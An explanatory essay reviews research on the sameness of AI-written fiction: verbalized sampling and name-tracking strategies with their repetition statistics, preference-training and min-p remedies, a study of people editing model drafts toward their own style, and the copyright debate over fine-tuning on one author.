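Part of the gap between people and models comes from how the researchers retrained the scoring program. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every paragraph by a published MFA student a 7.5, so the program could have learned to give high scores to anything that looked human. This objection applies less to the difference between the two prompts, because models wrote the text for both. That difference fits the earlier example of the ferryman, who became interesting only when an editor invented a woman with a bicycle. A model that replaces weak phrases has no such material to add unless the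 user supplies it.

### Asking for several answers at once

Paragraphs can improve and still resemble one another. Keeping the highest-scoring of 20 revisions might make prose more uniform, since the same scorer is used every time. The nine writers ranked each set of versions separately, so they would not have noticed similarities across sets.

In "Verbalized Sampling," Zhang and colleagues trace the sameness of model output, known as mode collapse, to raters' preference for familiar text. To reduce it, they propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability, and then picks one at random, weighted by the estimates.

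In the example of the soldier's return, an ordinary request would usually produce the ending with the dog. A model that has to list five endings will probably use the dog only once, so the empty house and the dentist may also appear. The method needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internal probabilities, so anyone with a chatbot can use it. However, the model generates the probability estimates as text, and a model that overrates the dog may still give it most of the probability.

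The method also keeps no record of earlier requests. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried it on character names, Elara remained the most common name throughout one model's run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12 per cent of characters.

### Eight ways of naming characters

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared eight strategies for naming characters across their 20 models. The table shows seven of the strategies. The third column gives the Slop Ratio, the chance that two characters share a name, and the last gives the share of characters in the English stories whose first names appear in American Social Security records.

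| Strategy | What happens | Slop Ratio | Real first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | The model names characters as it likes | 7.3% | 52% |
| General warning | The user tells the model to avoid clichéd names | Slightly higher | 46% |
| Banned list | The user forbids the model's 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer | A second agent checks names against a database and asks for changes | 1.0% | 38% |
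| Verbalized sampling | The model leaves blanks for names, then proposes five sets with probabilities | 0.8% | 43% |
| Sampling with a penalty | As above, but repeated names become less likely | 0.5% | 44% |
| Sampling with a limit | As above, but a program rejects repeated names | 0.4% | 44% |

The general warning made repetition worse in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be chance.

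The banned list suppressed the names it contained, but the models began overusing others, such as Hemlock in Gemma 3's output. Llama 3.3, which had seldom named its characters, began naming them, often Zorvath or Zephyrine, which raised its Slop Ratio from 2.8 to 8.1 per cent. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. The new names were also stranger. In German, the share of characters with real names fell from 43 to 9 per cent.

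The eighth strategy was to write the story with blanks for the names and fill them in during a second step, without asking for alternatives. Elara was still the most common name in eight of 19 models.

The last two strategies in the table add a memory to verbalized sampling. A program records how often each name appeared in the model's earlier stories and how often it has appeared in the current batch, and gives the name a score equal to the larger of the two. The chance of choosing a set of names is then

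P(set) ∝ p × exp(−λs)

where p is the probability the model stated for the set, s is the total score of its names and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model offers Elara with a probability of 0.8 and Maud with 0.2, and a fifth of all characters so far have been called Elara. Without a penalty, Elara wins 80 per cent of the time. With λ at 10, Elara's weight falls to 0.8 × e⁻², or about 0.11, and its chance of winning falls to 35 per cent. The strictest version simply rejects any set containing a name that has reached 2 per cent of characters, unless every set contains one.

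Verbalized sampling cut repetition by 89 per cent without tracking, and adding tracking raised the total reduction to 95 per cent. The strict version used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request, an extra cost that is small for one story but large for a company that serves millions.

The figure of 0.4 per cent also depends on how names are counted. Sampling produced many full names, and the program treated Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, although a reader tired of the name Kaelen would object to both. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names, the strict version's Slop Ratio was 1.0 per cent, barely better than the reviewer's 1.08 per cent.

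Three people also compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. Where a majority preferred one story's names, they chose the strict version over the ordinary one in six of eight pairs, but when asked which story was more creative, they chose the ordinary one in seven of ten. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and one of the three people was the study's first author. Varied names don't seem to make a story better, which is unsurprising, because readers complain about the name Elara only after seeing it in several stories.

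New names don't change the plot either. When the models had no pictograms to work into a story, the general warning about clichés left their stories almost exactly as similar to one another as before. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest extending the tracking method to stock phrases but haven't tested this. They predict that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer".

### Changing the model or its choice of words

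Developers can also reduce sameness at its source by changing what preference training rewards. Mozo Quesada and colleagues review several such methods. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues' Diverse Preference Optimization chooses training pairs of answers by rarity as well as quality. If two endings to the soldier's story are equally good, ordinary raters slightly prefer the one with the dog, but this kind of training can reward the one with the dentist. It works directly against typicality bias, but developers have to decide how to measure rarity and how much quality to give up for it.

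Samuel Paech and colleagues trained a model to avoid particular overused words and phrases. The training suppressed about 90 per cent of them and reduced quality by less than 1 per cent. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 with this training, the balloon effect returned, and new favourite names became more common as the old ones became rarer. The training halved the concentration of stock sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish one unchanged.

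Other methods change how the program picks each token. Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at one-tenth, a top token with a probability of 0.9 rules out everything below 0.09, which prevents nonsense after a phrase like "She put the kettle", where only one word fits. When the top token has a probability of only 0.2, anything above 0.02 remains available, which allows variety where many words would fit. However, min-p doesn't detect when a name has appeared in a hundred other stories, and most users of commercial assistants don't have access to the probabilities it requires.

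Training methods also require access to the model itself, and developers must repeat the work for each new version. But they could help users who don't know about mode collapse, a model's tendency to produce similar outputs, and so never think to ask for five endings.

### Making a draft sound like oneself

A person can also rewrite the model's draft. The professional writers in the editing study did this well, but they were editing for quality. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people can edit a draft into their own style.

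The 81 participants chose writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology. For some tasks they listed a few details and wrote the text alone. For others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into a draft of about 150 words, which they then edited for at least two minutes.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with a program trained to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the model's writing by 0.41. The edited texts moved more towards their editor's style than towards other people's, so participants were adding their own style as well as traits common to human writing.

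The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editors' own. They varied more than the raw drafts but much less than what the participants wrote alone, and a person's edited text was more like other people's edited texts than like that person's unaided writing. Participants made different changes but all left the same things alone.

The participants mostly didn't notice, and rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. In future, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft than write unaided. Another 20 preferred to write alone, and they cared more about the drafts' lack of originality than those who preferred editing did.

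Their edits help explain the result. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling or added religious language. One improved "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" by cutting it to "an amazing man", but others added clichés of their own, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives". Most of the changes Baumler and colleagues describe are to words, punctuation and single phrases, and a reader may recognise a model by broader habits that these changes don't affect.

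The measured gap may be larger than the real one. Participants wrote alone on different tasks from the ones they edited, so some of the difference that the program measured may come from the type of text, such as vows or an apology, rather than the style. The program may also measure features that don't matter to readers. Only the participants judged how the texts sounded, and they had just finished writing them. The intended recipients, such as a future spouse in the case of wedding vows, would be better judges.

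Some readers object that nobody put any effort into AI-generated text. Editing by hand addresses this objection better than the other remedies because a person has worked on the text, but it may reduce sameness less than editors believe.

### Short passages and borrowed voices

Most of these studies used short texts. The imitations were at most 450 words long, the edited paragraphs about 400, and the vows and apologies about 150. Dhillon expects the imitation of a voice to carry over to longer works, since a voice is recognizable quickly. He expects plot, pacing and consistency over tens of thousands of words to be harder, and thinks a writer would for now have to direct the model scene by scene. If so, a large part of the $25,000 in the cost comparison would still go to a person.

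The remedy that experts liked best, fine-tuning on one author, also depends on that author's work. GPT-4o can leave its usual style when fine-tuned on Han Kang's writing, but it takes on a style that she spent decades developing. Nobody has shown that the same method can produce a good style that isn't an existing author's, which is what a general assistant would need.

The researchers bought the electronic books they used, but buying a book doesn't mean its author has agreed to be imitated. Dhillon calls consent the central ethical issue and wants licensing schemes that authors can choose to join. American copyright law protects an author's words but not their style, so the legal argument is about copying the books to train the model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court accepted training as fair use but didn't excuse the company's use of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled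 for Meta but accepted that large numbers of machine-written books could unlawfully harm the market for the originals.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that fair use should not cover a model fine-tuned on one author's books to imitate that author. They suggest that developers could make general models refuse requests to write in a living author's style, but admit that users can reword the request. Their evidence of market harm is indirect, since they measured which unlabeled excerpts readers preferred rather than which books people would buy.

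Readers could also tire of any improved style. If a company made one of these voices its assistant's default, readers would meet it as often as they now meet ChatGPT's, and the experiment does not show that they would still like it. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the judges could not see whether it would repeat itself from scene to scene. Researchers could check this by generating a few hundred scenes from one such model, at $3 for 100,000 words, and counting the names, images and plots that recur.
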